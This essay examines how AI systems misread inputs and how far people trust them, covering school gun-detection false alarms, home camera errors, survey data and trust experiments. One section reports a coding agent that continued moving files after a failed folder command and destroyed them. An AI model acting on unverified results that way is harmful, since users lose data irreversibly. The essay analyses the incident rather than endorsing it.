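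It is less clear that this was a misreading, because people also disagreed about the image. Omnilert's reviewer also took the object for a gun. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that the image looks like a gun to most people, even after they know it isn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert did not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

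The best evidence that the image was readable is that the three officials cancelled the alert. They took about two minutes and had a short video as well as the still image, whereas Omnilert says it verified and forwarded the alert within seconds. A longer look also helped people count the legs of altered animals. The software's verdict may also have influenced Omnilert's reviewer, an effect known as automation bias.

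Omnilert and the school system both said the program had worked as intended. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, explained that the program is supposed to send an alert when it finds certain characteristics, so that people can check. This is a fair description of a screening tool, which should refer doubtful cases for review. But it's a weaker claim than being able to tell guns from everyday objects, and it means the system depends on how well people handle its alerts.

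The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias, noting that the software doesn't use race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told WMAR-2 News that he still thinks the system singles out Black people. Software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if a dark object is harder to see against some hands than others. Settling the question would require comparing how often the software raises false alerts about students of different skin colours in similar scenes.

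### How people turned a false alert into a police search

The principal, Kate Smith, reported an alert that colleagues had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. She had opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector general's report, zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. Smith told investigators that she noticed the message only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

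The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that Smith overrode the cancellation, which suggests that she knew about it. The inspector general's account points to an oversight instead. Either way, she was not supposed to act on the alert alone. The school system says that administrators like her receive these messages only for awareness, and it expects them to work directly with the central safety office.

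The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for review, but the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Fifteen people had received the original alert, including ten from the police department, so quite a few people could have passed it on after it was cancelled.

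Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but found no attendance logs to confirm it. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. These changes would not make the software better at recognising chips, but they might have prevented the search, because human reviewers had already rejected the alert when the principal reported it.

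Omnilert apologised to the students in November 2026 and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The statement is right, but it leaves out that the company's own reviewer had approved the alert.

### Were 99 per cent of the alerts false?

The lawsuit, citing the inspector general, says that more than 99 per cent of alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. Some news reports, including The New Republic's, present this as the inspector general's own conclusion. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes the figure to the lawsuit but also says that the inspector general's report found it.

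The finding was narrower, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts it then forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. (Newsweek produced this article with an AI assistant, and the title misspells the company's name, so some caution is in order. The Baltimore Banner's report on the same investigation confirms the second figure.)

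An alert that doesn't require the police isn't necessarily false. Some of these alerts involved replica weapons, and a person might well want a camera to flag a realistic toy gun in a school corridor. An alert about a real gun worn by a police officer would presumably also count as not requiring the police. So the software must have been wrong in fewer than 99 per cent of alerts, though nobody has published the actual figure.

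But the 99 per cent figure also leaves out most of the software's mistakes. Of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, the monitoring filtered out 9,600 and forwarded 400, and fewer than four of those required the police. The least flattering measure is therefore that fewer than one in 2,500 flags led to a call the police needed to receive.

These figures also cast doubt on the software's confidence ratings. According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood alert a 90 per cent probability of a gun. If that rating were reliable, about nine in ten alerts with the same rating would involve a gun. Unless most forwarded alerts had much lower ratings, it can't be reliable.

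### How accurate cameras can produce mostly false alerts

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. Let g be the share of scenes that contain a visible gun, t the share of those that the software flags, and f the share of harmless scenes that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alerts that are false = (1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + gt)

In this example, only the rough number of cameras is real. Suppose 7,000 cameras each judge one scene a minute for ten hours a day, which makes 7,000 × 60 × 10 = 4.2 million judgments a day. If the software wrongly flags one harmless scene in a million, it will raise about four false alerts a day. Suppose a real gun appears in one scene every 100 days and the software always catches it. Over those 100 days there will be about 420 false alerts and one real one, so 99.8 per cent of the alerts will be false even though the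 software judges 99.9999 per cent of the scenes correctly.

The example shows that software can be good at telling guns from harmless objects even when nearly all its alerts are false, though a person who knows only the share of false alerts might think otherwise. Overall accuracy is also a useless figure for a seller to advertise. Software that never raised an alert would miss the only gun in the same 420 million scenes, but that would be its only mistake, so its overall accuracy would be higher than the working system's.

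Engel says that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. He represents the students, but his figure is consistent with The Baltimore Banner's report that staff received thousands of alerts. It would add up to between 4,000 and 9,000 over two years, depending on whether one counts only school days. If these are forwarded alerts, and Omnilert filtered out 96 per cent of the flags before forwarding, the software flagged about 300 objects a day, or one in 14,000 of the invented 4.2 million scenes. The true number of scenes depends on how one counts, because the software examines individual frames and neighbouring frames are nearly the same.

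Whether 12 alerts a day is too many depends on what people do with them. If trained staff cancel each one within two minutes, as they did at Kenwood, handling them takes at most 24 minutes a day. But an alert may also have a tiny chance of sending armed officers to a group of teenagers, and over thousands of alerts that will eventually happen.

### A missed gun and a clarinet

Omnilert could reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but then the software would miss more real guns, which the company says is the worst possible outcome. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, claiming that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting. Matthews reports that the student also accuses the company of not properly disclosing how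 camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. CBS News describes the gun as hidden. If no camera had a clear view of it, the software didn't misread anything.

Baltimore County had another false alarm later in 2025, at Parkville High School. AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) records that police responded and found no threat. Staff relocated students, so a false alarm can disrupt a school even when police don't draw their guns.

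A rival system made a similar mistake in Florida. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, and its analysts check each detection before anyone calls the school. Their check didn't prevent the alarm, and the school went into a code red lockdown.

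The principal, Melissa Laudani, then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests the student had been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the analysts may have had an image that was hard to judge quickly, and once again the alert seems to have been triggered by how someone held an object as well as by its shape. Still, it seems a bit unfair to hold the student responsible, because children pretend that things are guns all the time and a system for schools has to cope with that.

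The district pays $250,000 for the service. It called the system an effective deterrent but did not say how many alerts were genuine. ZeroEyes has released little information about the system's accuracy. Baltimore County's figures are unusual, and they exist mainly because people complained to an inspector general with the power to investigate.

### Brake lights and a raccoon

Home cameras now describe what they record, and their errors are often easier to recognise as misreadings. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes Kristi Buckley in Houston, whose Wyze camera notified her at work that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car. The camera also reported a tornado when a funnel-shaped reflection appeared in her window.

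On Long Island, Tauf Chowdhury's Ring camera identified a fat raccoon as a dark-coloured bear. In Florida, Vanessa Soderstrom's Blink camera reported her niece's reflection as someone at the sliding door. It later identified Soderstrom as a brown bear when she was sweeping the yard in brown clothes.

These cameras mistook common things for rare ones, whereas the models that counted two ears on a four-eared rabbit made the opposite error. Fires and bears are much rarer than brake lights and raccoons, so a system that relied more on expectation would have done better here. Expectation led Chowdhury to doubt the bear before he had seen the video. The makers may prefer false alarms, since a customer will forgive one more easily than a missed fire. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the newspaper that such systems "really don't have any common sense", but poor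 light and reflections probably explain at least as much as a lack of common sense does.

Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby replied that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with users' responses, but that the models still have billions of unique situations to learn. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that customers like knowing that a package has arrived. Neither company gave an error rate in the article. Buckley loves her camera, which can identify blue jays.

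We can't tell from a dozen anecdotes whether "usually" means 90 per cent or 99.9. Suppose a million cameras each send ten descriptions a day. About 10,000 of those would be wrong at 99.9 per cent accuracy and a million at 90 per cent, and a reporter could write the same article in either case. Ring's spokesman said there were more than 100 million active Ring and Blink devices but would not say how many customers use the AI descriptions, so outsiders can't estimate how many descriptions are sent.

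The anecdotes also over-represent false alarms. People check an alert about a bear or a burning house at once, and they tell their friends if it was wrong. If a camera described a burglar as a neighbour, the owner might never open the video. William Dickey, a Blink customer in Maine, deliberately tested something similar by standing in front of his camera in a horror-film clown mask. The alert accurately said that a person was standing on the porch and looking around, but it left out the mask, which most people would have mentioned.

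### An agent that lost the files it was moving

A person can ignore a wrong description of a raccoon, but a coding agent acts on its own interpretation, often several times before anyone checks. In July 2025, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, published an account of how it destroyed a folder of files.

The user had asked the agent to move the files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create that folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file, giving it the name intended for the folder. Each later file then gets the same name and replaces the one before it, until only the last is left. When the agent looked for the files, it couldn't find them and told the user that it had failed completely.

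The request was clear, but the agent was apparently wrong about the result of its own command. If the computer returned an error message and the agent took it for success, that was a misreading that anybody used to a command line would recognise. If the command failed silently, there was no message to misread, and the agent's mistake was not checking. The user's diagnosis, made afterwards, doesn't fully settle which happened. Listing the contents of the new folder before moving anything would have prevented the loss in both cases.

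The later steps caused the damage because each one depended on the first having worked. The models that Laban and colleagues tested kept relying on their early solutions in a similar way. A user can reject a bad answer in a chat, but here the files were gone before the user knew anything was wrong.

Losses like this seem uncommon even among agents' failures, judging by the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Developers can guard against them, even without knowing the exact rate, by keeping a copy of the files somewhere the agent can't write to.

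## Surveys of what people believe about AI accuracy

Most Americans and Britons seem to expect chatbots to make mistakes, and in nearly all the surveys only a small minority describe them as close to infallible. Pollsters ask separately whether people expect mistakes, whether they trust AI in general and whether they check its answers, and the figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

### How accurate people say chatbots are

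Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 US adults from 20 to 26 October 2025. Its report, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, found that 18 per cent of people who get health information from chatbots rate that information as highly accurate, while 23 per cent rate it as not too accurate or not at all accurate.

In *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), Pew Research Center asked half the sample "how accurate is the health information you get from each of the following?" People rated only the sources they used at least rarely, so 1,057 people rated chatbots.

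| Accuracy of health information (per cent of people who use the source) | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not too or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 19 | 47 | 30 | 4 |
| Major health websites | 10 | 38 | 42 | 9 |
| Government health agencies | 4 | 21 | 55 | 19 |
| People with a similar health issue | 3 | 19 | 64 | 13 |
| AI chatbots | 4 | 13 | 58 | 23 |
| News organisations | 2 | 11 | 58 | 28 |
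| Social media | 2 | 5 | 44 | 47 |

(The 18 per cent combines the first two columns, which add up to 17 here because of rounding.)

Only 4 per cent of respondents rated chatbots "extremely accurate" on health, the answer that anyone who thought chatbots never made mistakes would presumably choose. Even that figure probably overstates how many people think chatbots are infallible, because nearly five times as many gave health care providers the top rating, and few of them can think that doctors never make mistakes.

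The most common answer, "somewhat accurate", is hard to interpret. One person might choose it for a source that is wrong one time in 20, and another for a source that is wrong one time in three. So we can't tell from these ratings whether people underestimate how often AI models are wrong.

Users rate chatbots much more highly when the question isn't about accuracy. In the same survey, 48 per cent of users called them highly convenient for health information. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) also asked people who use chatbots for health information how helpful it was. Twelve per cent said it was extremely helpful, 34 per cent very helpful and 48 per cent somewhat helpful. An answer can be helpful without being fully reliable, for instance if it suggests what to ask a doctor, so these ratings don't show that users think chatbots are nearly always right.

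*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. About half never use a chatbot. Most of these non-users said possible inaccuracies were at least part of the reason, though the most common major reason was lack of interest.

*Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results* (Swenson and Sanders, 2024) reports an earlier poll by the Associated Press, the research organisation NORC and USAFacts. About two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI tools give reliable and factual information, and 8 per cent thought that chatbots' results were always or often factual. That poll included people who didn't use chatbots and wasn't about health, so the higher figure of 18 per cent in Pew's survey doesn't show that trust has grown.

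### People who have never noticed an error

YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* takes its headline figure from people who use AI for facts every day, 11 per cent of whom said they had never encountered a hallucination. The article defines hallucination broadly, as incorrect or made-up information. Among everyone who uses AI for facts, the share was higher, at 17 per cent, although the headline makes daily users sound unusually naive. Daily users were also more likely to say they encountered errors very or fairly often (33 against 23 per cent).

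The one in nine in the headline make up roughly 1 per cent of British adults. About 62 per cent of Britons use AI, 11 to 16 per cent of those use it for facts every day, and the one in nine are a share of these daily users. The article doesn't give the sample size. If YouGov questioned 2,000 people, about 140 to 200 of them would be daily users, and the one-in-nine figure would have a margin of error of around 5 percentage points.

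People can also truthfully say they have never noticed a chatbot make an error and still expect errors in future. Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers contain an error and the user spots every one. After ten questions, the user still has about a 60 per cent chance of having seen no errors, but after 300 they would have seen about 15. A daily user who reports never seeing an error has therefore probably overlooked some, unless they only ask questions that chatbots usually answer correctly.

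Errors are easy to overlook when people can't judge the answer. In Pew Research Center's October survey, half of US adults said it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. Pew also reported in October 2025 that about half of Americans who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. Of this group, a third generally found it difficult to tell what was true, 24 per cent found it easy, and 42 per cent weren't sure.

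YouGov also asked Britons to rate their trust in sources of factual information from 0 to 10. Many people use AI chatbots to look up facts, but only 14 per cent of respondents gave them a 6 or higher, about the same as for tabloid newspapers (13 per cent) and far below Wikipedia (41 per cent) and television news (46 per cent).

### Complete trust in summaries

The BBC's audience research, released with the broadcasters' audit of October 2025, is the strongest evidence that people expect AI to be right, but reports of it give different main figures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes that 42 per cent of UK adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, writes that over a third trust AI assistants to summarise the news accurately. "Over a third" is an odd way to describe 42 per cent, so one of them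 is probably wrong. Both put the share at almost half among people under 35.

Even a third is more than twice the share of Britons who gave chatbots a 6 or higher for factual information. People may reasonably think that summarising a text is easier than answering factual questions, because the machine is given the text. The form of the question may matter too, since it is easier to agree that you trust something completely than to give it a ten on a scale where you are also rating Wikipedia. In everyday speech, "completely" also allows for exceptions, so someone who trusts their dentist completely may still think the dentist could make a mistake.

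Still, this result is a reason not to dismiss the popular complaint altogether. Misreading matters most directly in summaries, and the assistants in the audit misread some of their sources. If a third or more of adults really expect accurate summaries every time, many of them will be wrong about some of what they read.

### Looking up the answer in a database

One possible reason for trusting a chatbot is a mistaken idea of what it does. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of their data, reports these answers:

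- 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28 per cent said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned.
- 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6 per cent said a person in the background writes the answer.

The second answer is correct. With four options, random guessing would have produced 25 per cent correct answers, so few people can have known the answer. Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent answering correctly and 44 per cent choosing the database.

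The database answer is closer to the truth than it looks. Many assistants now search the web before they reply, and a user who sees links under an answer has some reason to think the assistant looked it up. The "exact answer" part is wrong, because the model still writes the text itself and can misread the pages it found.

The analysis suggests that believing chatbot answers come from a database may lead people to trust them too much. That is plausible, but a person may also think the database is full of mistakes, and the analysis doesn't report whether people who chose the database trusted chatbots more than others did. Surveys find that frequent users trust chatbots far more than other people do, but regular users were about as likely as the public as a whole to choose the database, so the belief can't explain much of that difference.

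The same analysis claims that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, because only 51 per cent chose the right meaning of "hallucination". Another 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. But the question seems to test vocabulary, since someone who has never heard the word used this way may still know that chatbots invent things.

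Many people use chatbots as if the chatbots looked things up. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, asked 239 users of language models whether they used them to find facts quickly, like a search engine, and 68 per cent said yes. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 29 per cent named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, and only 3 per cent named search engines. But that question was about what people associate with the term "AI", so it doesn't show how they think a chatbot works.

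### Doubting AI without checking it

In April 2026, the security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK, most of them chatbot users. According to F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 89.5 per cent of users said that checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but 35.5 per cent rarely or never checked and another 34.6 per cent checked only sometimes. F-Secure sells protection against online threats, so it has an interest in showing that people need help.

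The 35.5 per cent figure is also ambiguous. F-Secure's summary says it refers to answers that sound confident, but the chart presents it as how often people check answers in general. When F-Secure listed risky behaviours, only 30.9 per cent of users said they had relied on an answer without checking it, although anyone who rarely or never checks must have done so unless they never act on the chatbot's answers. The two results suggest that people's survey responses depend a good deal on how the question describes the behaviour.

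Surveys by researchers with no commercial interest also depend on people's own accounts. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey that asked 1,000 US adults from YouGov's panel how often, how and why they verified chatbots' answers. People may remember one careful search but forget twenty answers they accepted without checking, and those who think they ought to check may exaggerate how often they do. Logs or experiments are better for measuring what people actually do.

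People who rarely check a chatbot's answers may still expect some of them to be wrong. Suppose a user thinks that one answer in ten is wrong, a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, and checking takes two. Using an answer unchecked wastes one minute on average, so it makes sense not to check. The same user should check every answer about how much medicine to give a child. A survey that measures only how often people check doesn't show whether they check the answers that matter.

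Nearly half (47.3 per cent) told F-Secure that they don't question an answer further if it sounds right, which is a more worrying reason for not checking than lack of time. People who do this can still catch errors that sound wrong, but a misreading often sounds right. Everything in the answer may be true, and the user notices the problem only by comparing the answer with the original request.

Checking an answer doesn't always help, either. Most people who check do so by searching online, but one in five ask the same chatbot again, and it may repeat its mistake, as models usually did with the altered pictures.

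### Who trusts chatbots most

The clearest difference is between frequent users and everyone else. Of people who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45 per cent called it highly accurate in Pew's October survey, compared with 13 per cent of those who do so sometimes or rarely. The frequent group was small, probably fewer than 200 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. In YouGov's survey, 43 per cent of Britons who use AI for facts every day gave it a 6 or higher for trust, compared with 3 per cent of those who have never used it. (The article also gives 14 per cent both for AI users and for all Britons, which is hard to reconcile with the 3 per cent for people who have never used it.)

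Using chatbots may make people trust them, or people who already trust them may use them more. Pew Research Center found that 60 per cent of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21 per cent of those who are more concerned than excited. This fits the second explanation. Social media shows a similar pattern, as 24 per cent of frequent users call its health information highly accurate, compared with 3 per cent of other users. Frequent users' higher trust in chatbots may therefore have little to do with AI in particular.

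Experience of errors also seems to affect trust in AI. Among Britons who use AI for facts, 21 per cent of those who often encounter hallucinations gave it a 6 or higher, compared with 35 per cent of those who encounter them infrequently or never. However, daily users report more errors than other users and still trust AI more. Perhaps they find it useful enough to put up with the errors, or think they can spot them.

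In F-Secure's survey, 41.4 per cent of people who use chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never check an answer, compared with 25.8 per cent of those who use them only for certain tasks or simple ones. F-Secure points out that using chatbots more widely might lead people to check less, or checking less might lead them to use chatbots more widely.

The evidence on age is mixed. The BBC found that people under 35 trusted AI summaries more than older people did, but younger and older Americans were about equally likely to call chatbots' health information accurate. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 59 per cent of those under 30 at least sometimes see news that they think is inaccurate, compared with 36 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may be better at noticing errors, or they may see more answers.

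General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to trust in its answers. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66 per cent) but also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48 per cent). All these surveys took place in the US and Britain, so their findings may not apply elsewhere.

### Being right and understanding the question

Nearly all of these questions are about whether AI gets its facts right, and hardly any are about whether it understands what people want. Someone might think that a chatbot always understands the question but sometimes has the wrong facts. Every survey above would count that person as a sceptic, even though they hold the belief that the popular complaint attributes to the public.

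Pew's question about personalisation comes closest to measuring whether people think chatbots understand them. Of 1,127 people who get health information from chatbots, 23 per cent called it extremely or very personalised and 47 per cent not too or not at all personalised. A chatbot that misread someone's situation would probably give advice that didn't fit, but a general question can also get an impersonal answer without being misread. Pew also found that 41 per cent considered the information extremely or very easy to understand, but that question was about people's understanding of the chatbot.

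A more useful survey would ask people how many of 100 ordinary requests they expect a chatbot to misinterpret. The answers would show how many people expect none, and researchers could compare the other estimates with how many such requests a chatbot actually misinterprets. Some users are aware of the problem, including a British man who told F-Secure that a chatbot can "miss context in subtle ways". Without such a question, though, nobody can say how many people agree with him.

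## Experiments on why people overestimate AI understanding

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether people trust chatbots too much, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. They can measure how confident people are in those answers, whether people correct them, and how much money people will bet on the next answer. Most of these experiments use factual questions or forecasts, which a machine can get wrong without misreading anything, so their results apply to misreading only indirectly.

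### Fluent and lengthy explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. The 301 participants, all US residents, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to the participants.

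To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the team used a score called AUC:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfectly separating correct from incorrect answers gives 1. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about likely mistakes that was in the models' probabilities.

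People were also too confident overall in the models' multiple-choice answers. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the team deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only about half of them right. Someone used to better answers would look overconfident on this set without being so in daily life. But the choice of questions can't explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

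Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make them better judges. In one part of the study, the team varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to an explanation of around 100. The AUC was 0.57 for the bare statements and 0.54 for the long explanations, which is no real difference.

The participants had some reason to accept the models' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Most participants didn't know the subject. With ordinary input, such as their own request or a photograph they took, people do know enough to judge the answer. A fluent explanation may then do harm by making them think they don't need to check, but this experiment did not test that.

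### Expecting a model that does hard things to do easy ones

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates.

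Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that people would revise their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. People reasoned about a model as a sensible teacher would about a student. If it failed an easy question about colour, they were likely to doubt that it could do complex chemistry, but they inferred little about its chemistry from a right answer.

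The same reasoning misled people about Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model correctly answered an economics question about income and saving but failed a sum with single-digit numbers. It also correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly wrong: stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games because he skipped school. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

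People learn to count long before they learn advanced mathematics, so it is reasonable to trust a person who has solved a research problem in mathematics to count the rings in a picture. Seeing a model solve the same problem is weaker evidence that it can count, because a model doesn't have to learn in that order. Developers can train a model extensively on mathematical arguments because they are text and software can check many of the results. Counting rings depends on whether the image encoder keeps neighbouring rings apart and whether the model includes each ring exactly once. A model can get much better at proofs without improving at either, and even GPT-6 Astra failed most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench.

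People may also be slow to learn that a model's skills are uneven. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Participants also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

Vafa and colleagues make a stronger claim, that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly because people trust them with the wrong questions. They scored the match between beliefs and results as

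score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the estimated probability that people give it beforehand, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 did best of eight models, with 0.569. With α = 99, it did worst, with 0.379, but the best model, Alpaca 7B, scored only 0.392. At that setting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that the model went on to get wrong. People would thus have given GPT-4 a chance of a little over 60 per cent on the questions it failed, and Alpaca almost the same. The difference is too small to support much of a claim about capable models. The result does suggest that people fail to anticipate any of these models' errors, though the beliefs are BERT's estimates and not direct answers from people.

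If people expect AI to master easy tasks before hard ones, as humans do, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So people may assume that an AI that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, yet not be especially alarmed when it fails at the easy ones.

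### The belief that machines are objective

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar gave the name "machine heuristic" to a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested something close to it by giving people identical advice under different labels. Participants made an estimate, received advice that supposedly came either from an algorithm or from other people, and could then change their estimate. The researchers calculated

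weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice that it was 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end up at 152 by moving 45% of the way toward the advice, and at 149 by moving 30% of the way.

| Task | Participants | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as other people's |
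|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People preferred the algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict that result, the researchers on average expected the opposite. In another experiment, participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, and when it was their own, 66 per cent did.

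Participants would have done better to follow the algorithm's advice more closely, because the man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds and the advice was nearly perfect. These results therefore don't show that people trusted the algorithm too much. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, and participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way towards it. A group of 70 national security professionals discounted advice from both sources, and was less accurate than the general public when the advice was labelled as coming from the algorithm.

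Believing that an algorithm is objective also differs from believing that it understands. A person may trust an algorithm with a calculation because it has no feelings or favourites, but doubt that it would understand what they mean by "somewhere nice for dinner". People often expect machines to overlook what is distinctive about a case, which would lead them to expect misreadings. People don't always prefer algorithms, either. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when they had a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings, and many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it.

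### What happens after people see a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The five studies had almost 2,400 participants in total, and the task was to forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by airline passengers. In four of the studies, participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, made their own, did both or did neither. They then chose whether to bet on the model or on a person, usually themselves.

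The model was more accurate than people in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Among those who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than participants who hadn't seen it perform. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves less, from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

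These findings fit with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to start with fairly high expectations of an algorithm and lower them sharply after seeing it make mistakes.

But people can lower their expectations only if they find out about the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every forecast, whereas chatbot users aren't told when the chatbot has misread their question. Someone who would abandon a chatbot after a few obvious misreadings may use it for years without noticing subtler ones.

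People don't always react so strongly, even when they see the mistakes. In the diagram experiment, the average bid was 27 cents after one mistake in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the same error rate to continue and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They bid less than the tool seemed to be worth, which is the reverse of overestimating it, but they also reacted too little to each further mistake. (They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about themselves.)

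People can also reject an AI's judgment when they shouldn't. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that this happens in lie detection when an AI confidently judges that someone is lying. People are probably less ready to follow a machine when it accuses someone than when it guesses their weight, because an accusation is more serious.

### ELIZA and the feeling of being understood

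In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy, though it had no representation of what unhappiness is. Weizenbaum later described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The tendency to attribute understanding to such a program became known as the ELIZA effect.

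The story is a single anecdote, and wanting to be alone may not show a belief that the program understood, since people also want to be alone when they write in a diary. Still, users who attributed any understanding to ELIZA were mistaken. Current models respond correctly to far more of what people write, so it is harder to tell when someone overestimates how much a model understands.

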